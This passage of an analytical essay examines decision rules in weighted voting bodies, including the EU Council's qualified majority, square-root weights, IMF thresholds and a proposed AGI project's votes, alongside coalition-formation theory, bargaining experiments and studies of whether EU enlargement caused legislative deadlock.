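The first three rules have the same L, although A is almost four times as high under the first as under the third. L depends only on the number of states required, because a few large states are enough to meet any of these population tests.

Raising the population threshold from 50% to 60% lowers A much less than raising the threshold for states by the same ten points. Baldwin and Widgren attribute this to the concentration of population, since six states had about three quarters of it. Such unequal weights make high totals more common than they are in the count of states, where every state has the same weight.

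Their explanation is sound, but rounding exaggerates the contrast. Sixty per cent of 27 is 16.2, so the rule requires seventeen states, or 63%. Rounding also affects their example of how enlargement lowers A, in which a 60–60 rule gives 13.1% with 25 members and 8.5% with 27. With 25 members, 60% is exactly fifteen states, and 21.2% of coalitions have at least that many. With 27 members, 22.1% of coalitions have at least sixteen states, but only 12.4% have at least seventeen. Most of the fall therefore comes from rounding 16.2 up to seventeen rather than from the two additional members.

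In September 2023 a Franco-German working group revived the 60–60 rule, recommending it for a reformed Union without examining its effects. Petróczy and Csató examined them in a larger study, which computed A and each member's exact Shapley–Shubik index for every combination of a population threshold from 51% to 80% and a required number of states from eleven to twenty. The 60–60 rule reduces A from 13.2% to 8.4% and shifts power strongly towards small states. No rule with a population threshold above 68%, or requiring seventeen or more states, keeps A at its present level.

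They then looked for changes that governments might accept, on the assumption that a state will resist a reform that costs it much of its share of power. These rules have small largest losses:

| Population needed | States needed (= L) | A | Largest relative loss of power share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% (present) | 15 | 13.2% | – |
| 64% | 15 | 14.2% | 2.5% (Poland) |
| 61% | 14 | 20.8% | 2.0% (Spain) |
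| 57% | 13 | 30.1% | 3.2% (Germany) |
| 67% | 16 | 8.8% | 3.2% (Romania) |

Lowering both thresholds together can raise A with little change in the states' shares, because a lower population threshold reduces the large states' shares and a lower required number of states increases them. With 61% and fourteen states, A rises by more than half and every state's share changes by less than 3.5%. L and A also rank these rules in the same order by ease of passing, since the number of states changes along with the population threshold. B would be four in every row as long as the four-opponent rule remained.

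At present Germany has 18.6% of the population and 17.9% of the power. Poland has 8.4% of the population but only 6.8% of the power, and Malta has 0.1% of the population and 0.8% of the power. The shares of the Netherlands and Romania, each with about 4% of the population, barely change under any of the combinations. Twenty states have more than their proportional share of power, but only about a quarter of the Union's people live in them.

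Petróczy and Csató also find that every rule with a higher A than the present one reduces the power share of either most states or the states where most people live. As noted earlier, a member's power can rise even when its share falls, so these states could still gain power from such a reform. A proposal from the time of the Nice negotiations illustrates how large that effect can be.

### Weights from square roots

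Lionel Penrose, who first measured voting power, also asked how much of it each country's representative should have if all citizens are to have equal influence. Suppose a country has K voters, each of whom tosses a coin, and its minister follows the majority. One citizen's vote decides the minister's position only if the others are evenly split, which happens with probability about √(2/(πK)). In a country with four times as many voters, each citizen is therefore half as likely to be decisive. To compensate, its minister needs twice the power in the Council, so power should be proportional to the square root of population.

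Życzkowski and Słomczyński designed a voting rule on this principle for the EU's 25 members in 2004. Each state's weight is proportional to the square root of its population, which gives Germany 10.4% of the total and Luxembourg 0.8%. A proposal needs only 62% of the total weight to pass.

They chose a quota of 62% to make each state's power match its weight, since the two usually differ. They computed every state's normalised Banzhaf index at a range of quotas and added up the squared differences from the weights. The sum has a clear minimum at 62%, where every state's index agrees with its weight to within about a hundredth of a percentage point. At that quota, a government could read its power directly from its weight without calculating the index. Large states have more power than their weight at lower quotas and less at higher ones.

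The proposal was an alternative to the Nice rules and to the draft European constitution of 2003, under which a decision needed the support of thirteen states with 60% of the population. All three apply to the same 25 countries.

| Rule for 25 states | L | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Nice | 13 | 3 | 3.6% |
| Draft constitution | 13 | 3 | 22.5% |
| Square-root weights, 62% quota | 9 | 5 | 16.6% |

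L and B alone don't show how easily each of these three rules lets proposals pass. Nice and the draft constitution have the same L and the same B, but A is six times as high under the draft constitution. The square-root rule seems the easiest to pass proposals under, because it requires the fewest states to pass one and the most to block one. But its A is lower than the draft constitution's. Square roots spread weight more evenly than population does, so a random coalition reaches 62% of the square-root weight less often than it reaches 60% of the population.

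Felsenthal and Machover had recommended a similar rule for 27 members, with square-root weights and a quota of 60%. It has an L of ten, a B of five and an A of 19.8%. Poland's share of the total power would have fallen from 7.4% under the Nice rules to 6.6%, but its absolute Banzhaf index would have risen from 0.03 to 0.16. Every other member's index would have risen too. Baldwin and Widgren describe Spain and Poland fighting hard to keep the Nice rules, under which they were almost as powerful as Germany. If members vote by coin toss, those rules gave the two countries a larger share of a much smaller total than the square-root rule would have.

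The choice of quota matters as much as the choice of weights. In Felsenthal and Machover's comparison of nine voting rules for a European Union of 28 members, square-root weights leave 61% of divisions deadlocked with a quota of 60%, and 94% with the traditional quota of 71%.

A weak point of the principle is its assumption that citizens of the same country vote independently. If they tend to share opinions, the majority in a large country is usually wide, and the square-root rule no longer follows. Petróczy and Csató therefore use population itself as their standard of fairness. They cite a theorem by Kurz and colleagues that if opinions are correlated within countries but not between them, equal influence for all citizens requires Shapley–Shubik indices proportional to population. The disagreement is about how the members should share power and does not affect the values of L, B or A.

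### The International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial difficulty. Each of its 191 members appoints a governor, usually a finance minister or the head of the central bank, to its highest body, the Board of Governors. Every member has the same number of basic votes, plus one for each 100,000 units of its financial contribution. (The IMF calls this contribution a "quota", so "threshold" is used here for the votes needed to pass a decision.)

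Most IMF decisions take a simple majority of the votes, but major ones need 70% or 85%, depending on the subject (Congressional Research Service, *The International Monetary Fund*). *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2026) lists the United States with 16.49% of the votes, followed by Japan (6.14%), China (6.08%), Germany (5.31%), and France and the United Kingdom (4.03% each). Adding up the weights from the largest down gives L and B.

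| Threshold | L | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 9 | About 50% |
| 58% | 13 | 6 | 26.2% |
| 70% | 22 | 4 | About 2.5% |
| 85% | 47 | 1 | Below 0.01% |

Petróczy calculated A for a quota of 58%. The figures for quotas of 70% and 85% are approximations that treat the United States separately and assume that the other 190 members' total yes vote is normally distributed. The same method reproduces her figures for quotas of 58% and 59%.

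At the 85% threshold, the United States can block any decision by itself, because the other members together have only 83.5% of the votes. No other member can do this alone, but Japan, China and Germany could do it together. Passing a decision takes at least 47 countries, as the 46 largest fall short of 85% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Unlike in the EU Council, L, B and A all lead to the same conclusion here, because a single set of weights applies at every threshold.

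The weights are hard to change because they are tied to members' economic size and to long negotiations. The threshold is easier to move, so Petróczy asked which threshold would bring each member's power closest to its share of the votes. She computed the normalised Banzhaf index of all 191 members for every threshold from 50% to 87%. She then compared these indices with the voting shares in several ways, including the sum of the differences, the sum of their squares and the largest ratio between power and votes for any country.

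Power matches votes most closely at a threshold of 58% or 59%, depending on the measure. At 50%, the United States has 23.3% of the power with 16.5% of the votes, and nearly every other member has a slightly smaller share of the power than of the votes. At 58%, the United States has 16.9% of the power, and no member's power differs from its votes by more than about 3%. But this fairer division would leave the body considerably less able to act, as A falls from about one half to 26%, L rises from nine to thirteen and B drops from nine to six.

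Her result is close to the 62% that Życzkowski and Słomczyński found for the Union, and a formula she quotes from Ruff suggests why. If the wᵢ are the members' shares of the votes, the threshold at which power best matches weight is roughly

½(1 + √Σwᵢ²).

This formula gives a threshold of 61% for the IMF and 62% for the square-root weights of the 25 EU states. In a coin-toss vote, the yes votes average one half of the total and have a standard deviation of ½√Σwᵢ², so the formula puts the threshold one standard deviation above the average. A normal variable exceeds that level about 16% of the time. In a body without very large members, A stays near 16% however many members join, provided that the threshold is lowered towards one half according to the formula. The EU governments instead held the threshold fixed, which does not keep A near 16% as members join.

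Petróczy's figures give the United States only 2.9% of the power at a threshold of 85%, the same as Japan, China and Germany, even though this threshold gives it a veto that none of the others has. The figures are the same because nearly all winning coalitions at 85% have barely enough votes, so the loss of any large member would defeat them. Japan is therefore critical in almost every winning coalition and the United States in every one, a difference that hardly affects an average over all coalitions. The difference appears only when nearly everybody else agrees, since the IMF can go ahead without Japan, which leaves 93.9% of the votes, but not without the United States. B shows this difference directly, so here the head count is more informative than the power index.

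Petróczy uses the Banzhaf index because the Shapley–Shubik index can differ greatly from it when one large member faces many small ones. In her example, one member has 20% of the votes, equal small members share the rest, and the threshold is 50%. As the number of small members grows, the large member's normalised Banzhaf index approaches 100% and its Shapley–Shubik index approaches 25%. The best threshold for the IMF may therefore depend on which index is used, but her study does not test this. L, B and A do not depend on the choice of index.

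All these figures are for the full membership. According to the IMF, the Board of Governors normally meets once a year and may delegate all but certain reserved powers to the Executive Board. The Executive Board is a smaller body, so its figures would have to be calculated separately.

### A project with one majority member

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) sketches an organisation in which democratic governments would jointly build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would have 52% of the votes from the start, eight other founding members would share 15%, and other countries could acquire most of the rest. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so L and B would both be one, and the United States could pass or stop anything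 by itself. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. (The draft treaty attached to the proposal leaves out the founders' condition.) At least six of the nine founders would have to agree, and all nine together have 67% of the votes, so L would be between six and nine, depending on how the smaller holdings are divided. B would still be one, because the other members have only 48% of the votes without the United States. The paper is tentative about the details, but argues that American control of ordinary decisions makes the project more feasible and "allows for swifter decision-making". The rule for ordinary decisions can never deadlock, but its A is one half, the same as if the nine founders had one vote each and decided by simple majority. Any gain in speed would therefore come from the United States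 not having to persuade other members.

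## Whether the smallest winning coalitions actually form: theories and experiments

L was three in the Council of 1958 because France, Germany and Italy could win by themselves. But the rule did not require them to work together, so L is a guide to how a body decides only if coalitions of that size tend to form. Political scientists have argued about whether they do since the 1960s, and economists have tested the question by paying people to bargain under weighted votes.

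### Fewest votes or fewest members

William Riker, an American political scientist, argued in 1962 that winners have a reason to keep their coalition small. If their gains come from the losers, a member whose votes they don't need takes a share and contributes nothing. Under Riker's "size principle", as given in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*, people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger". Because the size depends on what they believe will win, a leader who is unsure of some votes will want a few spare.

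Riker measured a coalition's size by its votes, so Brams and Fishburn (1995), in *When is Size a Liability?*, distinguish coalitions in which every member is critical from those that also have the smallest total weight. Michael Leiserson, who studied factions in Japan's governing party, counted members instead. He expected the winning coalition with the fewest parties to form, because fewer parties can reach a deal more easily.

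The two theories can predict different coalitions. Suppose party A has 45 seats, B has 20, C has 19 and D has 16, and a majority is 51. A can win with any one partner, and the pair would have between 61 and 65 seats. B, C and D can also win together, with 55 seats. Leiserson's theory predicts one of the pairs because they have the fewest parties, while Riker's predicts B, C and D because they have the fewest seats.

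Whether B, C and D should prefer to join A or each other depends on how the winners divide the gains. If they divide cabinet posts in proportion to seats, D gets 29% of the posts with B and C and 26% with A, and B and C also do better without A. If the partners share equally, each of the three gets half in a coalition with A and a third in a coalition with the other two.

In the Council of 1958, all four minimal winning coalitions had exactly twelve votes, so the size principle does not distinguish between them. Leiserson's theory predicts the coalition of France, Germany and Italy.

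### Power indices that count only these coalitions

Several power indices assume that only minimal winning coalitions matter. Braham and Steffen (2002), in *Local Monotonicity of Voting Power*, describe the two older ones. John Deegan and Edward Packel assumed in 1978 that only these coalitions form, that each is equally likely, and that its members share the prize equally. A member's index is its expected share. Manfred Holler's Public Good Index counts the minimal winning coalitions that each member belongs to and rescales the counts to add up to one. Holler had in mind a public good, which every member of the winning coalition enjoys in full, so members don't divide it. Larger coalitions may still form, but only by luck, since their surplus members could have had the benefit without helping.

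Felsenthal (2016), in *A well-behaved index of a priori P-power for simple n-person games*, kept Deegan and Packel's equal shares but counted only the smallest winning coalitions. If there are m of these and member i belongs to mᵢ of them, the index is

mᵢ / (m × L).

The Council had one smallest winning coalition, so each large state gets 1/3 and the other states get nothing.

| State | Banzhaf (normalised) | Shapley–Shubik | Deegan–Packel | Holler | Felsenthal |
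|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy (each) | 0.238 | 0.233 | 0.208 | 0.200 | 0.333 |
| Belgium, Netherlands (each) | 0.143 | 0.150 | 0.188 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Holler's index gives Belgium the same power as France, because each belongs to three of the four minimal winning coalitions. Felsenthal's index gives neither Belgium nor Luxembourg any power, even though Belgium, unlike Luxembourg, could cast a decisive vote.

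*Power indices and minimal winning coalitions* (Kirsch and Langner, 2018) shows that the Shapley–Shubik index can also be calculated from the minimal winning coalitions alone. For France, the calculation starts with the minimal winning coalitions that contain it and adds up one divided by the number of members in each, which gives 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 5/6. It then merges the minimal winning coalitions in pairs, threes and so on, alternately subtracting and adding the same fraction for each combination that contains France. The result is 5/6 − 6/5 + 4/5 − 1/5 = 7/30, the figure in the table. Deegan and Packel's index leaves out these corrections for larger coalitions and divides the first sum, 5/6, by the number of minimal winning coalitions.

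Felsenthal's index can change abruptly when L does. France, Germany and Italy could not win alone in the Council decisions that also needed four states. The smallest winning coalitions were then the six with four states, so Felsenthal's index falls from 0.333 to 0.208 for France and rises from 0 to 0.167 for Belgium and from 0 to 0.042 for Luxembourg. France's normalised Banzhaf index falls only from 0.238 to 0.214.

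### What each index gets wrong

Felsenthal wanted an index that met all the postulates he and Machover had drawn up for measuring shares of a prize. He showed that his own index meets them all and that seven earlier ones each fail at least one. The table gives four of these postulates and, in the last row, another that he and Machover had once proposed.

| Postulate | Banzhaf (normalised) | Shapley–Shubik | Deegan–Packel | Holler | Felsenthal |
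|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A member with more votes never has less power | Keeps | Keeps | Breaks | Breaks | Keeps |
| Giving votes to another member never raises one's power | Breaks | Keeps | Breaks | Breaks | Keeps |
| A member with a veto gets at least 1/L | Breaks | Keeps | Breaks | Breaks | Keeps |
| Adding a new member with a veto leaves the others' relative power unchanged | Keeps | Breaks | Breaks | Keeps | Keeps |
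| Only members whose votes never matter get zero | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Breaks |

Holler's index and Deegan and Packel's both violate the first postulate under the rule [51; 35, 20, 15, 15, 15]. The member with 20 votes belongs to two minimal winning coalitions and each member with 15 belongs to three, so the lighter members score higher on both indices. Braham and Steffen describe a long dispute over such cases. Critics compare these indices to a thermometer that fails to rise in a flame. Deegan, Packel and Holler reply that if the account of how coalitions form is sound, power does not always increase with weight.

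The normalised Banzhaf index breaks the second and third postulates under the rule [8; 5, 3, 1, 1, 1]. The member with five votes has a veto, and L is two, so it should get at least half, but its index is 9/19, or 47%. Suppose it gives one vote to the member with three. A motion then passes exactly when both of them support it, and the giver's normalised index rises to 50%, although its absolute Banzhaf index falls from 9/16 to 8/16. Felsenthal's index for the giver is one half before and after the transfer, but it is also one half for the member with three votes, who has no veto beforehand.

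So Felsenthal's index passes his tests by ignoring much of the rule. A different index also passes them. It gives 1/L to each member with a veto and divides the rest equally among the other members whose votes can matter. For the Council, where nobody had a veto, it would give 1/5 to each state except Luxembourg.

*Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) extends the index to members who have already formed alliances. The alliances first form a winning coalition of as few alliances as possible and share the prize equally. Within each alliance, the smallest groups that could supply the votes it needs then divide its share in the same way. In the earlier example, where Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg form a five-vote alliance, any three of the four players (three large states and one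 alliance) can win, so each gets a quarter. The alliance needs to contribute four votes, which Belgium and the Netherlands can supply, so they get 1/8 each and Luxembourg still gets nothing. Belgium's index rises from zero to 1/8 even though no state's votes have changed.

### Testing members against votes

*Enlargement and the Balance of Power* (Montero, Sefton and Zhang, 2005) reports the clearest laboratory test of these ideas. In the experiment, 160 undergraduates at the University of Nottingham bargained in groups of three or four over how to divide 120 points. Anyone could propose a division at any time, and the first proposal to attract enough votes took effect. If a group had not agreed by a random deadline between five and ten minutes, everyone in it got nothing. Each student played ten rounds, with new partners each time, and earned about £12.

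One of their rules was [5; 3, 2, 2, 1]. The member with three votes can win with either of the members with two, and the three lighter members can win together. Every minimal winning coalition has exactly five votes, so the size principle does not favor any of them, while Leiserson's theory predicts the pairs. The pairs formed in 116 of 160 games, and the three lighter members won together in only eight. In the other games the coalition was larger than necessary. In the last four rounds, the pairs formed in 58 of 64 games and the three lighter members won together in one.

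Students learned to leave people out of their coalitions as the rounds went on. Across the three rules in the experiment, 17 of 48 groups divided the points equally among everybody in the first round, but only two did in the last. The share of minimal winning coalitions rose from 46% to 85%.

*Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2004) reports an experiment that tests whether players form the winning coalition with the fewest votes. Three players with 45, 45 and 9 votes divided $30 by majority, so any two could win. One player, chosen at random, proposed a division and the others voted on it. If it failed, there was a new draw. The two larger players had 90 votes together, while either of them had 54 with the smallest player. The sociologist William Gamson had predicted in 1961 that partners share in proportion to their votes, and that a player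 choosing partners will therefore always take the one with the fewest votes who can still give them a majority.

Among experienced players, those with 45 votes offered money to the 9-vote player 77% of the time and to the other 45-vote player 47% of the time (some proposals gave money to both). This gap may reflect a preference for light partners, but it could also come from the rule for choosing proposers. The chance of being the next proposer was proportional to votes, so the 9-vote player had less to gain by holding out and should have accepted less money. When each player was equally likely to propose, the figures were 61% and 45%, a difference too small to rule out chance. Heavy players kept a little over half the money, compared with the 83% they would have received under Gamson's rule, which divides it in proportion to votes.

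In these experiments, the number of members made a large difference and their weight made little. *Behavioral Identification in Coalitional Bargaining* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2005) reports another experiment that supports the finding about numbers. Five players divided $60 under the rule [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], where the heavy player needs one partner to win and the light players need all four of their votes to win without the heavy player. The standard model of bargaining by proposals, due to David Baron and John Ferejohn, implies that a light player who proposes should choose the heavy partner a quarter of the time and the other three light players the rest of the time. When experienced light players proposed minimal winning coalitions, they chose the heavy partner 74% of the time. They kept 52% of the money on average in those two-player coalitions, compared with 33% when they proposed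 a coalition of four.

The same study included a version in which players took turns naming the share they wanted. Every minimal winning coalition that formed in this version included the heavy player. This is weaker evidence, because the heavy player was likely to be called on early, and the four light players could hardly complete a coalition before then.

The bargaining procedure affects how often minimal winning coalitions, which include no unneeded players, form even when the votes stay the same. Under this rule, 73% of the agreements that experienced players reached by making proposals were minimal winning coalitions, compared with all of those they reached by making demands. Guerci, Hanaki and colleagues (2014), in *A methodological note on a weighted voting experiment*, repeated the Nottingham design but varied whether players kept the same role and whether they could approve several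 proposals at once. Both changes affected how often minimal winning coalitions formed. Aleskerov, Belianin and Pogorelskiy (2009) confirmed the basic Nottingham findings with independent data, but found that even slight preferences for some partners over others changed the players' shares and affected which coalitions formed. The percentage from any one of these experiments is therefore a poor forecast of how often minimal winning coalitions form in a real council.

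### Coalitions that hardly ever form still matter

Montero and colleagues also used the rule [5; 3, 2, 2], which drops the one-vote member from the previous rule. The heavy player still wins with either of the others, but now has a veto. The table shows how many of the 120 points the heavy player received on average in the last four rounds, along with the figures the indices imply.

| Heavy player's points | [5; 3, 2, 2] | [5; 3, 2, 2, 1] |
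|---|---|---|
| Actual average | 91 | 69 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 80 | 50 |
| Banzhaf (normalised) | 72 | 50 |
| Felsenthal | 60 | 60 |
| Deegan–Packel | 60 | 40 |
| Holler | 60 | 34 |

Felsenthal's index comes closest under the second rule. It also nearly matches the result for the one-vote member, predicting zero points against an average of less than one. But under the first rule it is the furthest off, along with the other two new indices. It also cannot explain why the heavy player earned 22 points less under the second rule, because the smallest winning coalitions are the same two pairs under both. Under the second rule, the three lighter members could also win together without the heavy player. They did so only once in those 64 games, but the heavy player could no longer demand as much from a partner who could win without it.

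So L can predict the number of winning members well but what they have to pay one another poorly, because those payments depend on the larger minimal winning coalitions. Lu and Stancsics (2024), in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, found something similar when three players could bargain as they liked. Stronger players earned more only if they could credibly threaten to form a smaller coalition and leave somebody out, and even then the payoffs were more equal than theory predicted.

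The timing of the division matters too. In the experiments with fixed proposals, people agreed on the partners and the division at the same time. *Commitment timing in coalitional bargaining* reports that when players can commit to a coalition before settling the shares, the shares are nearly proportional to votes. *Too Big to Prevail* finds that a player with more voting power can be worse off when the division comes later, because others fear what a strong partner may demand once the coalition exists. That would be a problem for L as a prediction, because L always counts the heaviest members, and if the others avoid them, the coalition that forms may well need more than L members.

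### Governments

Forming a coalition government is perhaps the closest real counterpart to these experiments, since the parties have a fixed number of ministries to share. Fréchette and colleagues note that parties tend to receive ministries in proportion to the seats they bring to the coalition, as Gamson predicted. By the earlier reasoning about parties A to D, this should favour coalitions with few seats over coalitions with few parties.

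Many governments fit neither theory. In Western Europe since 1945, roughly a third have had no majority in parliament, and many others have included parties whose seats they did not need. A minority government still needs a winning coalition for every bill, but its partners may change from one bill to the next, so the parties in the cabinet are not the coalition that L describes.

The Netherlands shows that the number of parties and the length of bargaining can rise together. A majority in its lower house is 76 of 150 seats.

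| Election | Fewest parties with a majority (L) | Parties in the government | Days from election to government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2 | 2 | 54 |
| 2017 | 4 | 4 | 225 |
| 2021 | 4 | 4 | 299 |
| 2023 | 3 | 4 | 223 |

After each of the first three elections, the government had exactly L parties. In 2021 L was four only because the three largest parties together had 75 seats, one short of a majority. After the 2023 election the coalition included a fourth party, the farmers' party BBB. It did not need BBB's seats in the lower house, but BBB was then the largest party in the upper house. The two-party government formed much faster than the others, which fits Leiserson's reasoning. But these are only four cases, and the table does not measure disagreement or distrust between parties, which also make negotiations longer.

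### A prize to divide or a policy to choose

In the laboratory, players profit from leaving somebody out because they divide that person's share among themselves. Coleman's objection that most votes have no prize to share applies to these experiments too. Supporters of a safety standard gain nothing by turning away a government that already agrees, so under the size principle they have no reason to stop at the smallest winning coalition unless the extra supporter wants concessions. The experiments are better evidence about political decisions that divide something like a prize, such as a budget or ministries.

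The experiments also provide little evidence about deadlock. A quarter of the possible ways to split the members into two sides produce deadlock under [5; 3, 2, 2], and an eighth do under [5; 3, 2, 2, 1]. Yet all 320 games that Montero and colleagues ran under these two rules ended in agreement, usually within a few minutes. Failure would have left everyone with nothing, so any two players with enough votes could find a way to share the payoff that both preferred. But a government that is content with the existing law loses nothing if a proposal to change it fails. If the member with three votes wants a stricter law and the two members with two votes each are happy with the present one, neither side has five votes, and no offer may persuade anyone to change sides.

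## Whether low computed effectiveness led to deadlock in practice

Ten countries joined the European Union in May 2004, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007. Researchers who had calculated A, the share of coalitions that can pass a proposal, expected the larger Council to have great trouble deciding anything, because A was about to fall from 7.8% to about 2%. Baldwin, Berglöf and colleagues (2001), in *Nice Try*, thought the Council would pass almost no new laws. Hosli and Machover (2004), in *The Nice Treaty and Voting Rules in the Council*, wrote that negotiations, which already took months and sometimes years, would take years and sometimes decades unless governments watered down their proposals.

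A stayed near 2% from 2007 until the present voting rule took effect in November 2014, long enough for the predicted deadlock to occur. L stayed at about half the membership, so it gave no reason to expect deadlock.

### How many laws the Council passed

Toshkov (2017), in *The impact of the Eastern enlargement on the decision-making capacity*, counted the legal acts that the Council adopted, alone or with the European Parliament, in each five-year parliamentary term. The table shows his counts alongside A.

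| Term beginning in July | A | Regulations | Directives | Decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Mostly 7.8% | 1,275 | 247 | 856 | 2,378 |
| 1999 | Mostly 7.8% | 827 | 276 | 1,131 | 2,234 |
| 2004 | 3.6%, then 2.0% | 854 | 220 | 1,340 | 2,414 |
| 2009 | About 2% | 876 | 206 | 1,815 | 2,897 |

The large drop in regulations came before enlargement, and the total rose afterwards. But the number of directives, which include many of the most important laws, fell by a quarter between the second term and the last, although the Commission adopted slightly more directives of its own.

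These counts are a crude test because they include acts that needed unanimity, to which this A does not apply, and treat all laws as equal. Baldwin and Widgren, two of the forecasters, make the second point in *Does the EU need a new Treaty?* (2007). A directive that opened up services across Europe counts the same as the 22nd amendment to a directive on dangerous substances.

Baldwin and Widgren checked their forecast against the first years after enlargement. The fifteen old members rushed laws through before May 2004, and a lull followed. Output fell more sharply in 2005 than it had in 2000, the year after the previous parliamentary election, but by 2006 it was close to its old level. Laws passed faster after enlargement than before. Baldwin and Widgren take this as support for their view, because a Commission that expected trouble would have proposed only uncontroversial measures. They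 may be right, but they could also have counted slower legislation as support, so the speed of legislation cannot test the forecast on this reading.

Europe's leaders began replacing the Nice rules before ever using them. Some take this as evidence that the leaders believed the rules would not work, but there are other explanations. Axel Moberg, a Swedish official who took part in some of the negotiations, writes in a 2007 paper for the Elcano Royal Institute that the large countries had hoped for more votes at Nice than they got. He also says that fears of paralysis came largely from voting-power studies. If so, the leaders' worries are not independent evidence that the studies were correct.

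### How long laws took

Studies disagree about the speed of EU law-making. König (2007) and Hertz and Leuffen (2011), in *Too big to run?*, found that it was slowing down. Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, found that enlargement had sped it up, as did Kaveshnikov and Domanov (2023), in *The impact of the EU enlargement on the speed of decision-making*. Toshkov found little change, and Bølstad and Cross (2016), in *Not all Treaties are Created Equal*, looked for the effects of new treaties rather than new members.

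Most of them use survival analysis, which estimates how quickly pending proposals become law and can include those still pending when the data end. The Cox model, a form of survival analysis, estimates how much each factor, such as the number of members, raises or lowers the rate of adoption. An interrupted time series compares the trend before a known date with the trend after it.

| Study | Proposals | Method | Result |
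|---|---|---|---|
| König | All from the Commission, 1984–1999 | Statistical analysis including governments' positions | Law-making slowed significantly, although majority voting helped |
| Golub | 1,669 directives from before the 2004 enlargement | Survival model | Enlargement and majority voting increased speed |
| Hertz and Leuffen | All directives, regulations and decisions proposed in 1976–2006 | Cox model | More members meant slower laws |
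| Toshkov | Acts needing the Parliament's agreement, proposed from July 1994 to 2012 | Survival curves before and after May 2004 | No visible difference overall; directives faster |
| Bølstad and Cross | Laws before and after the Amsterdam, Nice and Lisbon treaties | Interrupted time series | Amsterdam sped up law-making; Nice and Lisbon had no notable effect |
| Kaveshnikov and Domanov | Directives and regulations around the 1995 and 2004 enlargements | Interrupted time series and Cox model | Faster from 2004; no visible slowdown in 1995 |

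Golub argued that serious errors of method made the results of four earlier studies unreliable. König (2008) replied that several of Golub's own findings had changed direction between versions of his analysis, and called his conclusion about enlargement speculative. Golub's data also end too early to be evidence about the Nice rules.

Hertz and Leuffen's finding of a slowdown is the result most favourable to the forecasters, but it supports a different theory. They attribute the slowdown to the difficulty of organising agreement in a larger group, which would rise with membership even if a lower quota kept A constant. Their data end in 2006, before A reached its lowest point.

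Toshkov's data cover more of the relevant period. More than 60% of the directives proposed after enlargement became law within two years, compared with a little under half of the earlier ones. He attributes part of the increase to increasingly common early agreements with the Parliament. Kaveshnikov and Domanov point to new rules of procedure that the Council adopted just before the new members joined. The power to act, A, doesn't account for either change.

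The Nice and Lisbon treaties both took effect before their new voting rules did. The Lisbon Treaty came into force in December 2009, for example, but its new thresholds applied only from November 2014. A change in speed on the day either treaty took effect would therefore have had some cause other than the change in A, which fell under the Nice rules and rose under the Lisbon rules. This means the finding about the treaties is not direct evidence on A.

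Häge (2012), in *The Efficiency of Legislative Decision-Making in the Council of the EU*, tried to isolate the effect of the voting rule. He compared proposals from 2005 to 2011 in areas where the Lisbon Treaty changed the procedure with proposals in areas where it did not. Giving the Parliament an equal say more than doubled the time the Council took. But in police and criminal matters the treaty introduced majority voting and the Parliament's new role together, so Häge concluded that their effects could not be separated. He suspects that the same problem went unnoticed in earlier studies, including Schulz and König (2000), who found that majority voting shortened the wait for a decision.

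Häge also questions the reasoning behind the forecasts, because a large number of possible winning coalitions does not mean that any one of them will form quickly. A is based on a count of coalitions and does not measure time, so Hosli and Machover made an extra assumption when they inferred longer negotiations from lower odds of passage. None of these studies found the expected increase in duration.

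### How often governments were outvoted

Nugent (2016), in *Enlargements and Their Impact on EU Governance and Decision-Making*, reports that the Council holds an explicit vote in about 20% of the cases where it could. In another 10% or so, governments known to disagree choose not to record their disagreement. Voting did not become more common after 2004, and usually no more than two or three states abstain or vote against.

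The newcomers did not form a bloc. Between January 2007 and December 2015, Toshkov found 382 measures on which at least one government voted no or abstained, and 179 on which more than one did. The United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Denmark and Austria, all older members, were among the most frequent dissenters. The eastern members were distinct as a group only on environmental measures.

Toshkov also used experts' estimates of what governments wanted. On 79 of 115 disputed issues, most of the newcomers held similar positions, and the outcome was near their position in about half of these. In 28 cases they were also close to the status quo, yet the final law moved away from it in 15. Toshkov says that the newcomers were too small and too few to derail decisions. The ten that joined in 2004 did have too few votes to block a proposal (84, when they needed 90), but from 2007 the twelve had enough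 (108, when they needed 91). If nearly all of them had opposed a proposal that required a qualified majority, they could have stopped it, but Toshkov found no major initiative that they had blocked.

### Deadlock when everyone must agree

The Council had come much closer to paralysis in the 1970s, when the treaty's qualified majority had a power to act (A) of 14.7%, about seven times the figure under Nice. Nugent describes years of "Eurosclerosis", when governments argued over product standards for chocolate, beer and lawnmowers and passed hardly any internal market laws.

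The treaty allowed few majority votes, and under the Luxembourg Compromise, an informal agreement of 1966, virtually every significant decision needed the agreement of all the members. The governments informally renounced this practice at a summit in Paris in 1974 (Golub and Ovádek, 2024, *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*), but Nugent sees little willingness to vote before the early 1980s. The measures fit the record if one applies them to unanimity, the rule in use, rather than to the rule on paper. With nine members, unanimity has an A of 1/512, or 0.2%, an L of nine and a B of one.

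CIDOB (2025), a research centre in Barcelona, warns that the next enlargement could make the Union's slow decisions slower. Given what happened after the 2004 enlargement, this is hard to accept for matters decided by qualified majority. It is more plausible for foreign policy and taxation, where, as the Centre for European Reform's *Does EU enlargement require voting reform?* points out, each of 35 or more members would have a veto. B is already one and cannot fall further, but more members would be able to block alone. If each government independently accepts a proposal with probability 0.99, at least one objects 24% of the time with 27 members and 30% with 35.

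A member state can also block the removal of its veto, because the treaty clause for moving a subject from unanimity to majority voting itself requires unanimity. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for constitutional lawyers, the Commission has admitted that there is still no consensus on how to govern a Union of more than thirty members.

### The American veto at the IMF

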